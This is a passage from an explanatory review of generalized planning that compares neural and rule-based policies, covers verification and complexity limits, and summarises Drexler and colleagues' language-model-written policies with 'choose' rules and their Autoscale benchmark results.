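Reinforcement learning can train a network at the lower levels. Moose's regression, the soundness proofs for abstractions and the Lean theorems all need the last level. Ståhlberg and colleagues note that most work on general policies with deep learning doesn't use a planning representation. A network can take a camera image as input, while a rule needs another program to turn the image into facts such as `on(b2,b1)`. If that program sometimes gets a fact wrong, the rule is applied to the wrong fact, whereas a network trained on noisy images can learn to allow for such errors.

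Actions can also fail. A policy reads the state before each step, so if a block slips out of the hand, the policy can pick it up again. Learned rules can also recover this way. The Python and Lean programs that return a complete plan in advance cannot, unless someone reruns them after each failure.

The graph networks compared here make little use of these strengths. They read states as sets of facts, and those that score states need the domain to compute the successors. Once trained, the networks of Müller and colleagues need only a list of applicable actions, but their training relied on an optimal planner. None of these experiments included noise, so they don't show how much better a network would cope with it.

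### Proofs about networks

Bonet and Geffner say that deep policies are opaque and tend not to generalize as well as symbolic ones. When their own method failed to learn a correct policy, they could usually see why, for example because the grammar lacked a feature, whereas a network's failure in Rovers doesn't show its cause.

None of the graph-network papers guarantees success beyond a finite set of problems, and most report only coverage. In principle, V could be used in a termination proof the way the number of blocks above x is. But the proof would have to show that every move, in every problem in the class, lowers V by at least some fixed amount, which means following 30 rounds of arithmetic over an unlimited number of vectors.

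Verifiers for neural policies therefore work with problems of a fixed size. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use solvers to prove that a network never leads an agent from a given set of starting states into an unsafe state. Such a proof can cover a great many starting states, but only for a fixed set of variables, so a proof for six blocks does not cover seven. Such proofs also don't show that the agent ever reaches the goal.

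### Problems that need search

Neither neural networks nor rules do well in Sokoban, and there is good reason to think that no search-free policy can. Deciding whether a Sokoban instance is solvable is PSPACE-complete. Suppose a policy, whether a neural network, a set of rules or a Python program, solved every solvable instance in a number of steps polynomial in the instance's size, and each step took polynomial time. We could then decide in polynomial time whether any given instance is solvable, by running the policy for that many steps and checking whether it reached the goal. Almost nobody believes that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a PSPACE-complete problem.

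Networks are more useful in Sokoban when they guide a search. Distincter, which guides its search with graph networks, solved 32 of the 90 instances, compared with 13 for the lookahead policy of Aichmüller and colleagues. But planners like Distincter store the states they have generated, and there can be exponentially many.

Drexler and colleagues instead let a policy mark the few decisions that need search. Their policies have modes, which work like the states of a finite-state controller, and registers, which each hold an object. An ordinary rule that loads an object into a register must lead to the goal whichever suitable object it picks. They add a "choose" rule, which requires only one of the suitable objects to lead to the goal. If the first choice fails, the policy backtracks and tries the next. In Sokoban, pushing the wrong box can make the puzzle unsolvable, so an ordinary rule that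 picks either of two boxes would be wrong where a choose rule could work.

Their policy for Peg Solitaire has only five rules. Four of them form a loop that chooses a peg, chooses where it should jump, makes the jump and ends the move. The fifth makes the last jump.

### A bound on the depth of the search

The program that runs these policies does not need to store the states it has visited. Drexler and colleagues accept only policies that pass a termination test based on Sieve, and they prove that this also limits the length of every run. If a run repeated the same combination of mode and exact values of all the features, the steps in between would form a cycle. But the test guarantees that in any such cycle, some feature changes in only one direction, so it can't return to its old value. No combination can therefore occur twice, and a run can't be longer than the number of combinations.

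With 5 modes, one true-or-false feature and two features that count objects, for example, there are at most

$$5 \cdot 2 \cdot (n+1)^2$$

combinations for n objects. For 100 objects this is about 100,000, while the number of states can be astronomically large. The program only has to remember its current path, so it needs polynomial memory.

It can still take exponential time. If a run contains up to k real choices with at most B candidates each, the program may have to try

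$$1 + B + B^2 + \dots + B^k$$

sequences of choices. The language model that writes the policy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, therefore has instructions to keep the number of choices small.

Because the bound limits these policies to plans of polynomial length, they can't solve the Towers of Hanoi, where 20 disks need over a million moves and each extra disk doubles the number. Any class that such a policy solves must be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Choose rules let a policy solve some NP-complete problems, but no such policy can solve every solvable Sokoban instance unless NP equals PSPACE.

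### Where the new policies search well

Drexler and colleagues also tested 33 domains from another benchmark, Autoscale, with 30 instances each. The language model used "choose" rules in ten of these domains. Levitron, the strongest classical planner in the comparison, combines two ways of planning.

| Autoscale domains | Instances | Learned policies | LAMA | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 without choose rules | 690 | 676 | 513 | 531 |
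| 10 with choose rules | 300 | 183 | 193 | 237 |

The advantage over classical planners comes from the domains where the policies don't search. Where they do search, the results vary widely. They solved all 30 instances of Woodworking, compared with 16 for Levitron, but only 3 of Sokoban, compared with Levitron's 27. Remembering the choices already explored raised the total solved across the ten domains from 183 to 199, but meant that memory use was no longer bounded.

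Policies for the hard domains were also expensive to learn. The two Sokoban policies took about 10 and 11 hours and cost $73 and $48. The larger one has 182 rules, which makes it hard to call readable.

Choose rules can also make up for weak features. The policies can use database-style queries that relate more than two objects at once, which C₂ features can't do directly. When Drexler and colleagues removed these queries, the language model added choose rules in four domains that don't otherwise need them, including Rovers. The program then had to find by search what a better feature would have computed.

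Every policy in the study has a proof that it terminates on all instances of its domain. The proof that it reaches the goal covers only the training instances, as in the researchers' earlier work with language models. On a new instance, a policy may therefore stop without reaching the goal.
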